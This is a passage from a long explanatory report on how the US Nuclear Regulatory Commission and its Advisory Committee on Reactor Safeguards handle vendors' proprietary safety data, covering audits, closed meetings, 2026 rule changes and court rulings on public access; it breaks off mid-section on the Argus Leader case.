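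A separate code gives the staff only partial independence from the vendor. They need the reactor's dimensions, materials and operating conditions to model it, and most of these come from the vendor. If both codes use the same figure for the fraction of caesium that leaves the fuel, and the vendor's tests underestimated it, the two results will agree and both will be too low. To check that figure, the staff need the individual test measurements, like those they requested from NuScale.

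Audit rules let the staff examine information about a vendor's own code, but not borrow the code and run it at the office. The staff can run TRACE or MELCOR there if they have properly obtained the inputs, which usually means the company has filed them. They may also have to keep some of their own results secret, since a rival could check its code against an NRC result almost as well as against one from the vendor.

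Confirmatory work needs people who can build a model and recognize an implausible answer. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop, which reported his remarks, adds that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. A smaller and less experienced staff would have to choose more carefully which results to recalculate, and might depend more on outside laboratories, though this is not evidence that the NRC has stopped checking any particular kind of result.

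### Experts from the national laboratories

The NRC hires specialists, many of them at the Energy Department's national laboratories, for work that its own staff lack the time or expertise to do. Contractors can join audit teams and use the online portals under the same ban on copying. For documents that a company has filed, paragraph (b)(6) of 2.390 lets the Commission have contractors inspect the secret material under a protective agreement. In the July 2026 eCFR text, it can do this even before deciding whether to grant the company's withholding request. The paragraph doesn't give the company a veto over the choice of contractor.

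The agreement matters because the Trade Secrets Act generally does not cover private experts. But the regulation doesn't specify how long the duty of secrecy lasts, what happens to a contractor who breaks it, or whether an expert who has read one vendor's test data may later advise a competitor. The risk in advising a competitor is hard to remove by contract, because experts still remember what they learned after they return the documents.

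A laboratory may also work for the company whose design it is helping to review, or for that company's rivals. Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act deals with this separately from secrecy by requiring prospective contractors to disclose possible conflicts of interest to the NRC. But people who understand an unusual fuel well enough to review it have often helped develop it, so a strict rule on conflicts could exclude the best-qualified reviewers.

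### Writing the safety evaluation

The staff explain their conclusions in a safety evaluation. For a topical report, the evaluation describes the vendor's method, the applicable requirements, what the staff examined, and why they accepted or rejected each part. It also sets conditions on later use, as it did for NuScale's equations.

A careful writer can explain much of the reasoning without revealing secrets. For example, writing that "the fraction is larger than every value measured in the tests" shows the public what kind of argument the staff accepted without disclosing a number. Writing only that "the fraction is acceptable" would give a rival no more information, but it would explain much less. Some of the reasoning can't be explained without the figures, however, especially where the staff discuss how widely the test results scatter or why they rejected certain data points.

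The vendor reads the draft before the NRC publishes the final version. In letters sent with draft evaluations of topical reports in the 2000s and 2010s, the NRC commonly gave the vendor ten working days to identify proprietary material. It then made the draft public and allowed another ten for comments on factual errors and clarity. The NRC asks the vendor because the vendor knows best which details it keeps secret, but the NRC decides what to withhold. If the final evaluation contains secrets, the staff keep the full version for the record and publish a copy with those passages removed.

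The vendor therefore has an opportunity that the public lacks, because a comment about a "factual error" can easily become an argument about whether a condition on the approval is necessary. The staff may also share draft audit summaries, and the NRC's 2019 instruction sets safeguards for this. The draft must first go through the same internal review as the final version, so that the company doesn't see it before the reviewers' managers do. A division director normally approves the sharing, or a more senior official if the matter is contentious or in litigation. The instruction gives factual accuracy and the protection of secrets as reasons for sharing. But the exchange can go well beyond proofreading, since the instruction also notes that the staff may tell companies their initial positions to explore the cost and feasibility of alternatives.

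Readers of the public edition of an approved topical report can see which questions the staff asked and roughly how the vendor answered, even where the figures are missing.

### Do audits hide the deciding evidence?

A critic could object that audits let the staff base a decision on evidence that neither the public nor a court can find. The NRC's own instruction to companies lends this objection some support. The agency tells them to set up their portals to keep the documents from "becoming an official agency record", so it arranges in advance to have no copy of what its reviewers read.

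NRC staff must not rely on anything that is missing from the docket. If a document seen in an audit supports a safety finding, the company has to file it, either in reply to a written request or voluntarily. The agency says licensing decisions "cannot be made solely based on an audit". An audit helps the staff decide what to ask for, and the evidence itself goes on the record, as NuScale's measurements did.

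The rule works well against an obvious abuse, such as approving a fuel equation because of test results that the company never filed, but less well when an audit removes a doubt. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the caesium fraction is too low at high temperatures, then drops the question after reading a convincing calculation on the vendor's portal. The safety evaluation cites the filed report, which does support the fraction, but doesn't mention that the reviewer doubted the report until reading the unfiled calculation. The reviewer might honestly say that the finding relied on the report alone.

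The instruction's wording also leaves the staff some discretion. In its background section, information the staff rely on "must be submitted on the docket", but in the section on conducting audits it only "should be". The staff also judge for themselves what they relied on. The instruction is internal guidance, which the agency can change more easily than a regulation.

The audit summary partly fills this gap because it identifies each document, so the NRC could ask the company for the calculation years later if the company had kept it. The instruction also says it is important to document in the record how the team addressed each item. Later readers would know where to look if the summary said "the staff questioned the fraction at high temperatures, and calculation X, revision 2, resolved the question," whereas a summary that only listed calculation X among forty others would identify it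 without explaining why it mattered.

Abolishing audits would probably make reviews worse. The staff would have to either ask companies to file far more documents, many of them irrelevant to the decision, or judge applications from summaries. Companies would have more reason to resist showing a calculation if every page became a permanent government record. Audits seem justified, but the NRC could make them easier to trust by always recording which doubts each audit resolved.

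### Reusing tests from the Energy and Defense Departments

The NRC's October 2026 rule on reusing Energy and Defense Department test data in commercial applications raises a similar problem on a larger scale, because another agency has already reviewed the evidence. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) explains that the NRC regulates commercial reactors, while the two departments can authorize noncommercial ones such as demonstration projects. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* reports that the NRC published the rule on 26 October, to take effect on 25 November 2026. We found no later notice confirming that it did.

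The idea came from Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to create a fast route for such designs and not to revisit risks that the departments had already addressed. The existing rules gave developers of novel reactors two ways to show that safety features work. In April, the NRC (2026) proposed a third way, in which a company could cite the earlier authorization together with successful testing. The company would have to explain how the authorization satisfied the NRC's requirements and address any changes to the design or site. The agency expected that it would not need to repeat the departments' technical reviews where they covered the same issues.

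Opponents thought this handed over too much of the NRC's job. Beyond Nuclear (2026), an anti-nuclear group, and twelve other organizations filed comments arguing that the proposal unlawfully changed the safety standard, and asked the NRC to withdraw it. The agency revised the rule instead. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the final version clarifies that applicants must still meet every requirement, and adds examples of information they can use. Applicants must also identify differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. The NRC maintained that the rule delegates none of the agency's functions and does not allow it to skip an independent review.

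An independent review could still mean either that NRC staff examine the original measurements and run their own calculations, or that they read the department's conclusions and check whether those conclusions apply to the new plant. The second approach would be much faster, and the April proposal seemed to expect it where the two reviews had the same scope. The measurements might then never reach the NRC's docket, even though the license depended on them.

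The staff may see some of the evidence earlier, while the departments are still reviewing it. E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* describes guidance, signed on 11 December, that lets NRC staff observe that work, ask questions and submit comments. This should help them judge how thorough the work was. But observation has the same weakness as an audit, since what a reviewer learns this way does not enter the NRC's record unless someone adds it. Separate guidance for applications that use the new route took effect on 23 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes it as a voluntary roadmap to the NRC's requirements.

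Some of the departments' data might also be classified, as commenters warned, especially if it comes from military projects. In August 2026 the Army's Janus program awarded up to $2.2 billion to five vendors to build and operate small reactors at military installations. ExecutiveGov names the program as one source of designs for the new route.

Classification would change the review more than a claim of commercial secrecy does. Any NRC engineer assigned to a review can read a vendor's proprietary test data, but only people with the right clearance and a need to know could read classified data. That might exclude some staff specialists and many laboratory experts. The vendor's affidavit and the NRC's balancing test would not apply either, because 2.390 treats properly classified material separately. The NRC could not decide that the public's interest in a test result outweighed the reason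 for withholding it, as it can with a trade secret.

The NRC's assurance that its reviews will remain independent does not answer this concern, because staff with clearances could review classified results independently and still be unable to explain publicly why they accepted them. How serious the problem is depends largely on how often it arises, and a reactor built for the military may produce plenty of unclassified data on its fuel and cooling. If it doesn't, the applicant could ask the department to declassify the results the NRC needs, or support its case with other tests.

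## How the outside advisory committee works with proprietary information

ACRS members work outside the NRC staff but can read the same confidential documents. A vendor's engineers may spend an hour or more in a closed session explaining proprietary test results to them. Most other outsiders can see such material only by joining a legal proceeding. The committee is therefore the main way for experts outside the staff's review to check how the staff interpreted the proprietary evidence.

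### The committee's legal duties

Congress added the committee to the Atomic Energy Act in 1957. Under Section 29, the Commission appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. They review safety studies and license applications that the Commission refers to them, and they advise it on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. The Commission can also give them other work.

Section 182b requires the committee to review every application for a construction permit or operating license for a commercial power reactor or a testing reactor. The committee must review a proposed license amendment only if the Commission specifically refers it. It must write a report on each application it reviews. The report goes into the record and must be available to the public except where security classification prevents this.

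That exception does not mention trade secrets. If the committee copied a vendor's test results into its report on a license application, the vendor would have trouble keeping them secret under the wording of section 182b, so the members have good reason to leave the results out. Topical reports are not license applications, and the committee's papers on them come under a different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which lets an agency withhold whatever the Freedom of Information Act exempts. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; Procedures for Meetings* (2017) does not make this distinction and puts the committee's reports in the public record.

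Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 so that the public could see who advises federal agencies and what they recommend. An advisory committee must have a balanced membership, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes. A federal employee called the designated federal officer approves the agenda and attends the whole meeting. These rules don't apply when NRC staff meet a vendor, so the committee often discusses a design more openly than the staff do.

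The NRC applies the law through Part 7 of its regulations. It rewrote Part 7 in August 2026, in the same direct final rule that dropped the statement of harm from secrecy affidavits. It is unclear whether that rule took effect on 26 October as planned, so the details below follow the August wording and note one place where the older wording differs.

### Members with ties to the industry

Members are special government employees, a category for people an agency expects to employ for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The Atomic Energy Act gives them daily pay and travel expenses. The Trade Secrets Act applies to them because they are federal employees, so a vendor doesn't need a separate contract with each member, as it might with a private expert. However, the Trade Secrets Act appears to cover only people who are federal employees when they disclose the secret, so it may not apply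 to former members.

Members also need security clearances, so the committee could in principle review classified data from a military reactor project. PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, which wrongly describes the positions as unpaid, says that candidates must be US citizens. Export controls on sharing nuclear technology with foreign nationals should therefore not keep any member from reading a document.

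Conflicts of interest are as hard to avoid on the committee as among the NRC's laboratory experts. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC appoints new members to ACRS* describes one appointee, Palmtag, who had worked for Studsvik Scandpower and for Global Nuclear Fuel, one of the companies whose reports the NRC reviews. Federal law lets such people serve on the committee but limits what they can work on.

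Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute, members may not take part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or a current employer. A member who works part-time at Westinghouse, for example, would have to stay out of the review of a Westinghouse fuel report. The NRC can waive the ban if it certifies in writing that its need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. Under a separate ethics rule on the appearance of bias, a member who left a company within the past year normally needs permission to work on a matter in which that company is a party.

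Once the year is over, a committee member who used to work for GNF can review GNF's work. This may help the committee, since the member knows where such calculations tend to go wrong, but the member may also be inclined to trust former colleagues. The member can also read the secrets of GNF's competitors and may later return to the industry.

The designated federal officer and the NRC's General Counsel check each member's interests and affiliations on appointment and every year afterwards. Under the NRC's August text, they should make sure that neither a special interest nor the appointing authority improperly influences the committee's advice. The appointing authority is the Commission, and it has considerable power over the members because they serve "at the pleasure of the Commission" under the same text. The Atomic Energy Act sets four-year terms but doesn't require a particular reason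 for removing a member early.

### Closing part of a meeting

On 3 February 2021, the committee held a 79-minute closed session on a GE Hitachi topical report about the BWRX-300's containment, the structure meant to hold in steam and radioactive material if the reactor leaks.

Closing a committee meeting starts with a request to the General Counsel. Under the NRC's older text the committee itself made this request, but under the August text the designated federal officer makes it. The request must cite an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. The fourth exemption, for commercial secrets, closely matches Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act.

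If the General Counsel agrees to close the meeting, the decision must be in writing and state the reasons, and anyone can ask for a copy. The Sunshine Act allows an agency to keep a meeting open in the public interest even when an exemption applies, but Part 7 does not require the General Counsel to explain why the public interest doesn't require an open meeting in each case. Part 7 also has no step for the public to object before the decision. Members of the public can send the committee a written statement, but the committee does not have to answer it.

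The NRC then announces the meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven calendar days ahead. The notice gives the agenda, identifies any closed part and cites the exemption. In exceptional circumstances, the NRC can give less notice if it explains why.

### Who stays in the room

A meeting on a vendor's report can have an open part and a closed part. In the open part, the vendor and the staff can describe the design, the method and the general results. Members of the public can listen, and can speak if they arranged it beforehand. Committee members have to save questions about proprietary figures for the closed part.

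Someone who works for neither the NRC nor the vendor may stay for the closed part of a meeting only if an agreement gives them access to the information under discussion. The 2017 procedures require them to notify the designated federal officer at least five working days before the meeting and provide the agreement's date, scope and project, along with the names and titles of its signatories. The officer checks that the agreement is still in force and covers the subject, so an agreement about Westinghouse fuel would not allow someone to attend a session on GE Hitachi's containment.

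This deadline can be very tight. If the NRC gave the minimum seven days' notice of a Wednesday meeting, the notice would appear on the previous Wednesday, and the holder of an agreement would have to contact the officer that same day. A public holiday in between would make the deadline impossible to meet. The committee could solve this by announcing closed sessions earlier. It may have changed the deadline, since PolicyRisk's *NRC ACRS Announces 2025 Meeting Procedures and Flexibility* (2025) lists a new edition of the procedures, dated 29 April 2025.

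Visitors may record only the open part, and the NRC restricts cameras so that nobody photographs a confidential document on a table. The committee publishes a transcript of at least some of the open discussion. It must also keep detailed minutes of the closed part, unless it has a full transcript. The minutes name the people present, describe each subject and include a copy of every document the committee received, or a description if a copy is impractical to attach. The chair must certify the minutes within 90 days. The NRC can then remove the vendor's secrets before releasing the minutes, but the government keeps on file both the full version and the documents, which the vendor can no longer withdraw.

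### Stating a concern without the data

The committee gives its advice in letters, usually to the NRC's chairman. According to the opening statement at a 2026 ACRS meeting, the committee "speaks only through its published letter reports" and anything a member says is only that member's opinion. A sharp question in a transcript may therefore have no effect if the other members don't share the concern.

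Suppose a vendor has tested its containment calculations against breaks in pipes up to 200 millimetres wide, but the largest pipe in the design is 300 millimetres wide, and both figures are proprietary. The committee could write that the tests do not cover the largest break the containment must withstand, and that the vendor should either run larger tests or show that its method overestimates the pressure from larger breaks. The public would learn what is wrong and what would fix it without seeing either figure. When the staff later publish their safety evaluation, readers can check whether it addresses the problem.

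They cannot tell how big the gap is, and the same sentence would also be true if the largest pipe were 205 millimetres. The committee can indicate the gap's size by how strongly it words its recommendation. For a small gap, it might suggest that the staff look at the question again before the operating license, while for a large one it might advise the NRC not to approve the method yet. A member who thinks the letter is too mild can add separate comments.

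The committee also has to be careful with comparisons. If it wrote that the tests covered two-thirds of the largest break, and the pipe's width appeared in a public drawing, a competitor could work out the limit of the tests. The vendor faces the same problem when it decides which figures to remove from a public report.

For some letters, even the subject of the private discussion is unclear. In July 2026, the committee wrote to the chairman about a proposed rewrite of the licensing rules. In that letter, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the members acknowledged that they had benefited from "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements". The acknowledgement lets readers know that the public meeting was only part of the discussion, but it doesn't help them judge whether the staff persuaded the committee to drop a concern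 in private.

### How much the committee does in private

Any NRC advisory committee that closes a meeting must publish a report at least once a year, with a summary that would inform the public. Moore (2021), in *Report on Closed Portions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Full Committee Meetings*, listed seven meetings with closed sessions in the year from October 2020 to September 2021. Moore was the committee's executive director. Three of the sessions dealt with topical reports:

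| Date | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2020 | GALILEO, a Framatome method for analysing fuel rods | 47 minutes |
| 1 December 2020 | Reactivity control in the BWRX-300 | 26 minutes |
| 3 February 2021 | Containment performance of the BWRX-300 | 79 minutes |

Together, the sessions took 152 minutes in a year. This suggests that the full committee kept most of its technical work open to the public. But the figure leaves out time spent in subcommittees, small groups of members who usually study a report in detail before the full committee discusses it. It also leaves out the time members spent reading proprietary documents on their own, which may well have been longer than the sessions.

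The other entries are harder to justify. At five meetings, the committee closed part of its discussion of "planning and procedures", and Moore gave no times for these closures. The subjects included the review of a license application from the company SHINE, future work with the Navy's reactor program, and the committee's own personnel needs. Moore gave the same reason for every closed session in the report: protecting proprietary information. That makes sense for a company's unannounced application, but it is a strange reason to close a discussion of personnel. Other exemptions cover internal practices and personal privacy, and perhaps Moore used one line for everything. Even so, the public could not tell which reason applied. Two of the entries read only "Sensitive Materials", which is not very informative.

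### A dispute over a severe-accident briefing

The law does not require subcommittee meetings to be open if the full committee will independently review the subcommittee's recommendations. According to the 2017 procedures, the ACRS chose to follow its rules for full-committee meetings anyway, as appropriate, so that the public could take part. E-mails from 2010 show how this worked when the NRC staff wanted a subcommittee to meet in private.

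The staff were finishing SOARCA, a research project that modelled severe accidents at the Peach Bottom and Surry nuclear plants and estimated the harm to people nearby. They were due to brief a subcommittee on 21 June. Elkins (2010) asked in *SOARCA request to close the June 21st subcommittee mtg. to the public* that the briefing be closed to the public because the draft report wasn't ready for publication. The staff were still working through comments from colleagues and outside reviewers and waiting for the two plants to check the facts about their equipment. Elkins wrote that an early release could confuse the public and the industry.

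Hossein Nourbakhsh, who received the request, objected the next day. He wrote that the reason given did not meet the requirements of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and he listed grounds that would, including national security, proprietary information and personal privacy. He suggested, as one option, postponing the meeting until after the draft was public.

The staff sent a new request four days later. They described the same unfinished draft and the same worry about confusion, but now cited an exemption for information whose early release would probably "significantly frustrate" a proposed agency action, in this case publishing the draft for comment later that summer. This argument is weak. Early release might have embarrassed the staff or made them answer questions about errors they were about to correct, but it is hard to see how it would have stopped them from publishing the finished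 draft. Elkins did promise to brief the committee again in open meetings later that year.

Nourbakhsh's objection made the staff name a legal ground that others could dispute, though the staff didn't change their reasons. The request had nothing to do with trade secrets. A committee that can close meetings to protect vendors' data may face pressure to close them for other awkward subjects, and someone has to be willing to refuse. Under the August 2026 text, a federal employee would formally make the request to close a meeting, instead of the committee. Members could still object, but Part 7 would no longer give them control over the request.

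### What the NRC is removing from the committee's work

In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to set deadlines for its decisions, including a maximum of 18 months for an application to build and operate a new reactor. Section 4(b) cuts the committee's functions and personnel to the legal minimum and focuses its reviews on unusual or new issues.

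The committee began to narrow its work before the NRC changed any regulations. At the 2026 meeting that opened with the statement about letters, the committee also said it was giving priority to new reactors and new safety standards, and would consider other subjects if the Commission asked. This could change how often the committee sees proprietary evidence, because vendors often file that evidence in topical reports. The BWRX-300 reports concern a new reactor, so the committee could still examine them as part of a license application. GALILEO is a method for analysing fuel in an established type of reactor, so a similar report today might reach the committee only at the Commission's request.

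On 17 November 2026, the NRC published the direct final rule that would write the committee's narrower role into its regulations. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The table combines accounts from The Vanguard USA and Gayed's (2026) *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors who favour deregulation.

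| Subject | Existing regulations | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| New construction permits and operating licenses | Committee must review | Committee must review, with a narrower scope |
| License renewals | NRC must send them to the committee | Only if the Commission asks |
| NRC's safety research | Committee reviews it every three years | No regular review |
| Studies of general safety problems | Committee can start them itself | Commission must approve |
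| Committee proposals for new regulations | NRC must respond within 90 days | No right to a response |
| Number of members | Up to 15, with no minimum | Up to 15, with a minimum of seven |

The committee has had nine members over the past year, and the NRC sought another with experience of new reactor designs in a Federal Register notice of 1 May 2026. The seven-member minimum therefore does not force anyone off the committee, and it would stop a future Commission from leaving most of the seats empty. But it would also let the Commission leave two seats vacant and lose the expertise of those members.

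Under the rule, the committee's reviews of new reactors would also exclude subjects that the NRC considers only loosely related to the safety of the plant, such as emergency plans for the surrounding area and defences against attack. For reactors built in factories, the committee would review the design when the company applies for a manufacturing license, and later applications for individual sites would not reopen questions already settled. As with a certified design, one mistake in reading the vendor's evidence could then affect every unit.

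Opponents may still be able to delay or change the rule. The direct final rule that the NRC split in January 2026 drew only eleven comments, but some were serious enough that the agency removed an amendment on aircraft impacts.

Congress may go further. The House passed H.R. 9613, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, in the week of 9 November 2026, as Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, reported. The bill was then waiting for action in the Senate. When the House Energy Subcommittee considered it in July, Representative Diana Harshbarger explained that it would direct the committee to focus on issues that:

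- relate directly to the reactor's design
- matter for safety
- are new
- have not come before the committee already

If H.R. 9613 is enacted, only Congress could reverse it, whereas a later Commission could reverse the November rule. The bill would also change the "minimum" to which the executive order can reduce the committee's work, because the Atomic Energy Act sets that minimum and the bill would amend the Act.

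The last condition could cause trouble when the evidence is proprietary. Suppose the committee accepts a vendor's fuel tests in 2027, and new measurements in 2031 suggest that the original ones were wrong. The fuel would no longer be new, and the committee would already have considered it. The measurements could reasonably be considered a new issue, but a vendor could argue that they aren't one. How much this matters depends on the final wording, and on whether the committee or the Commission decides what counts as new.

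### Should the committee concentrate on new designs?

Supporters of the change say a small part-time committee should spend its time where the staff have the least experience. The staff have reviewed many license renewals for reactors that have run for decades, but few molten-salt or gas-cooled designs. In the NRC's announcement, reprinted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), Chairman Nieh said the reform puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also publicly supported the rule. His support carries some weight because he knows the work, but he serves under the Commission that wrote the rule.

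People outside the agency have made a similar case. At a House Energy Subcommittee hearing in June, Maria Korsnick, head of the industry's trade group, argued that the committee could focus on new issues without losing its curiosity. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, said its second opinions were valuable to him when the Commission struggled with a technical question. He had taken part in a study that included interviews with more than 35 former commissioners and senior staff, and he thought the committee could become more efficient and stay independent.

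The savings are smaller than the argument about efficiency suggests. The Vanguard USA reports that the NRC estimates total savings of $16.1 million, or under $400,000 a year, which implies that the total covers about four decades. By comparison, the agency's proposed 2027 budget was already nearly $80 million below the previous year's, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

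Gayed calls the committee a bottleneck for 85 expected license renewals, but by his figures each one requires 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 of travel. All 85 would take about 7,400 hours, compared with 73,100 for the reviews of safety research. Each renewal review is about two weeks' work for one person. It could hold up a renewal for longer if the committee's calendar were full, but Gayed doesn't give a figure for the delay. The short review time also weakens the case for keeping the reviews, because the committee is unlikely to find a deeply buried error in 87.5 hours.

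The other changes give more reason to worry, because a committee that looks mainly for new technology may miss new problems in familiar designs. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a pressurized water reactor, a type that American companies had been operating since the late 1950s. Materials also age, and owners change the fuel and raise the power of old plants.

The NRC is also losing some of the people whose work the committee checks. Commissioner Crowell, who had warned about the departure of senior staff, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency might lack the right skills for some advanced reactors, especially when reviewing several designs at once. Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that the agency was changing how it does licensing as well as trying to work faster with fewer people. Crowell's concern supports focusing the committee on advanced reactors, as the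 rule does, but it is also a reason to keep the regular review of safety research, which includes the computer codes that staff use to check vendors' results. A vendor would have little reason to report a weakness in the NRC's own code, and the public could not find it by reading a safety evaluation with the figures removed.

The conflict rules could leave a small committee short of expertise on a particular design. Suppose only two of seven members understand the chemistry of molten salt, and one of them recently worked for the applicant. That member has to withdraw, which leaves one expert to question the vendor's specialists in the closed session. The other members can ask intelligent questions, but they may not recognize a bad answer. The committee can hire consultants, but they would face similar conflicts.

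The committee would lose the power to start its own studies, which seems the most serious change. At present, a member who notices the same weakness in two vendors' confidential reports can suggest that the committee investigate it, even though neither vendor could know about the other's problem. Under the new rule, the committee would have to persuade the Commission first. The Commission may well agree, but it also approved the agency's priorities and answers for its delays. The NRC could save most of the money and keep this safeguard by giving the committee a fixed number of hours each year for subjects it chooses.

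## How the public and opponents of a license can reach withheld documents

People outside the NRC and its advisory committee have two ways to get a document the agency has withheld. Anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act and, if the NRC refuses, ask a federal court to order its release. If the requester wins, anyone can read the document, including the vendor's competitors. People who oppose a license can instead join the licensing case and read the document under an order that forbids them to pass it on. Vendors find this easier to accept, but the readers cannot tell the public what they found.

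Both routes came up in a dispute over Bailly, a nuclear plant planned for Porter County, Indiana. In October 1972 opponents of the plant, who were already parties to the licensing case, sued the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, for its records. The agency handed over more than 11,500 pages, with deletions on about fifty of them. Judge Allen Sharp found that about 14 pages of the deleted material were proprietary. Most of these were charts of a General Electric system for handling the plant's waste gases. Another page listed every reactor vessel that Combustion Engineering was then building, with delivery dates.

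The government told the court that the opponents could have read the proprietary pages by agreeing not to share them, and the opponents did not dispute this. So the lawsuit was about whether everyone else could read them too. Sharp ruled for the agency. The opponents had not challenged the companies' explanations, and he thought unrestricted release would make companies less forthcoming, which could make safety reviews less thorough.

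### Requests and lawsuits

A requester needs no connection to the plant and does not have to give a reason. The NRC must answer within 20 working days, though it can extend this deadline in some circumstances. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The court makes its own decision, and the agency has to justify the refusal. The judge can read the disputed pages in private, as Sharp did. The owner of the information can also sue to stop the NRC from releasing it.

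This route is usually too slow for someone preparing to oppose a license. If the vendor objects to a release, the notice periods alone can take 60 days. The usual deadline for objecting to a license application has been 60 days after the NRC announces the opportunity for a hearing, so even someone who requested a document that day would probably get it too late.

Four court decisions have most shaped what a requester can expect. Two began with a request to the NRC for a document. The earliest was a vendor's challenge to the secrecy regulation, and the latest was a case about grocery stores.

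### Westinghouse challenges the balancing test

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission asked for comments on five ways of handling proprietary information, including banning it from license applications and protecting it only for a limited time. The NRC, which took over the work in 1975, chose a milder reform. Its 1976 regulation listed the agency's factors for deciding whether information was confidential, and set out the balancing test in nearly the same words it still had in July 2026. Westinghouse asked a federal appeals court to strike the regulation down.

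Gibbons (1977) rejected all six of Westinghouse's arguments in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The most important relied on section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the NRC use licensees' technical information only for defense and security and to protect public health and safety. Westinghouse argued that this barred the NRC from publishing trade secrets. The court agreed that Congress had wanted to protect companies' commercial rights, but found that publication can itself promote safety. The Act lets the public take part in licensing and lets courts review the result, and both can do so better if they know the basis for the decision. The NRC may therefore publish a trade secret from a licensing case to the extent that it bears on safety or defense.

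Westinghouse also relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids only disclosures made without legal authority. The court held that a valid regulation provides that authority. An NRC official who publishes a vendor's test data after properly applying the balancing test therefore commits no crime.

The decision kept the balancing test in force, but it did not order the NRC to publish anything or explain how much weight each side should get. It also reassured vendors partly by pointing to their right, under the 1976 regulation, to take a document back before publication if their secrecy request failed in a licensing case. Vendors have since lost that right and must now go to court to prevent publication after a refusal.

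### General Electric's criticism of its own reactor

In 1975 General Electric compiled several hundred pages of studies of its boiling water reactor. The compilation, known as the Reed Report, criticized the design, including its safety. The public learned that it existed when company employees mentioned it in congressional hearings in 1976 and 1977. The NRC obtained a copy for a licensing case in 1978, and citizens' groups then requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

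The NRC decided in October 1980 to release the report. A staff economist had concluded in a one-page memo that nothing in it needed to be withheld. The four commissioners then in office split evenly on whether publication would make it harder to get similar information. General Electric asked for the report back the next day, and when the NRC refused, the company sued.

In *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Posner (1984) rejected most of the company's arguments. General Electric claimed the report was not an agency record, and so not subject to the Act, because the NRC had received it in confidence and had used only parts of it. The court answered that agencies could escape the Act too easily if a promise of secrecy were enough. It added that the public has a legitimate interest in checking an agency's claim that only part of a document was relevant.

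The court also held that General Electric could not withdraw the report once someone had requested it, a rule that is now explicit in 2.390. It did not accept embarrassment as competitive harm, even though rivals would have wanted to show customers the company's criticism of its own product.

General Electric still won on one point. The NRC had dismissed its claim of competitive harm in one short sentence, without mentioning the company's affidavits or identifying the staff advice it had relied on. The court could not review a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so it sent the case back to the NRC for a better explanation. Posner thought the NRC would probably reach the same decision, but by then the report would be ten years old, and he wrote that the company had perhaps already won "by sheer litigation delay".

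After this decision, the NRC had to explain a release well enough to defend it in court. That is fair to vendors, but it gives officials a reason to prefer secrecy, because 2.390 does not require written reasons for granting a withholding request. The NRC has to justify withholding a document in court only if someone requests it and sues.

### Safety reports that the industry volunteered

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, companies that run nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that promotes safety. INPO collects information about problems at plants, including candid comments from employees, and sends its reports to its members and the NRC. The NRC receives them on the understanding that it will not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC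 for some of these reports. The NRC refused, and the group sued.

Courts were then using a two-part test from the 1974 case *National Parks*. Information was confidential if its release was likely either to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future or to cause the owner substantial competitive harm. In August 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington voted seven to four to limit this test to information that companies are required to provide. Buckley (1992) wrote for the majority in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily make it public. INPO did not publish its reports, so the NRC could withhold them without anyone having to show that releasing a particular report would do harm.

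The group had objected that an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing that companies would volunteer it, even though the agency could have demanded it. The court replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Under this ruling, public access to a safety report could depend more on how the NRC obtained it than on what it contained.

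The arrangement was already keeping some information from the public. *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had not issued its own notice about a potential problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. The plants received the warning each time, but the public could read only NRC notices.

### The Supreme Court drops the harm test

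The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores received through the federal food-aid program. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because they did not think disclosure would cause the stores substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2019.

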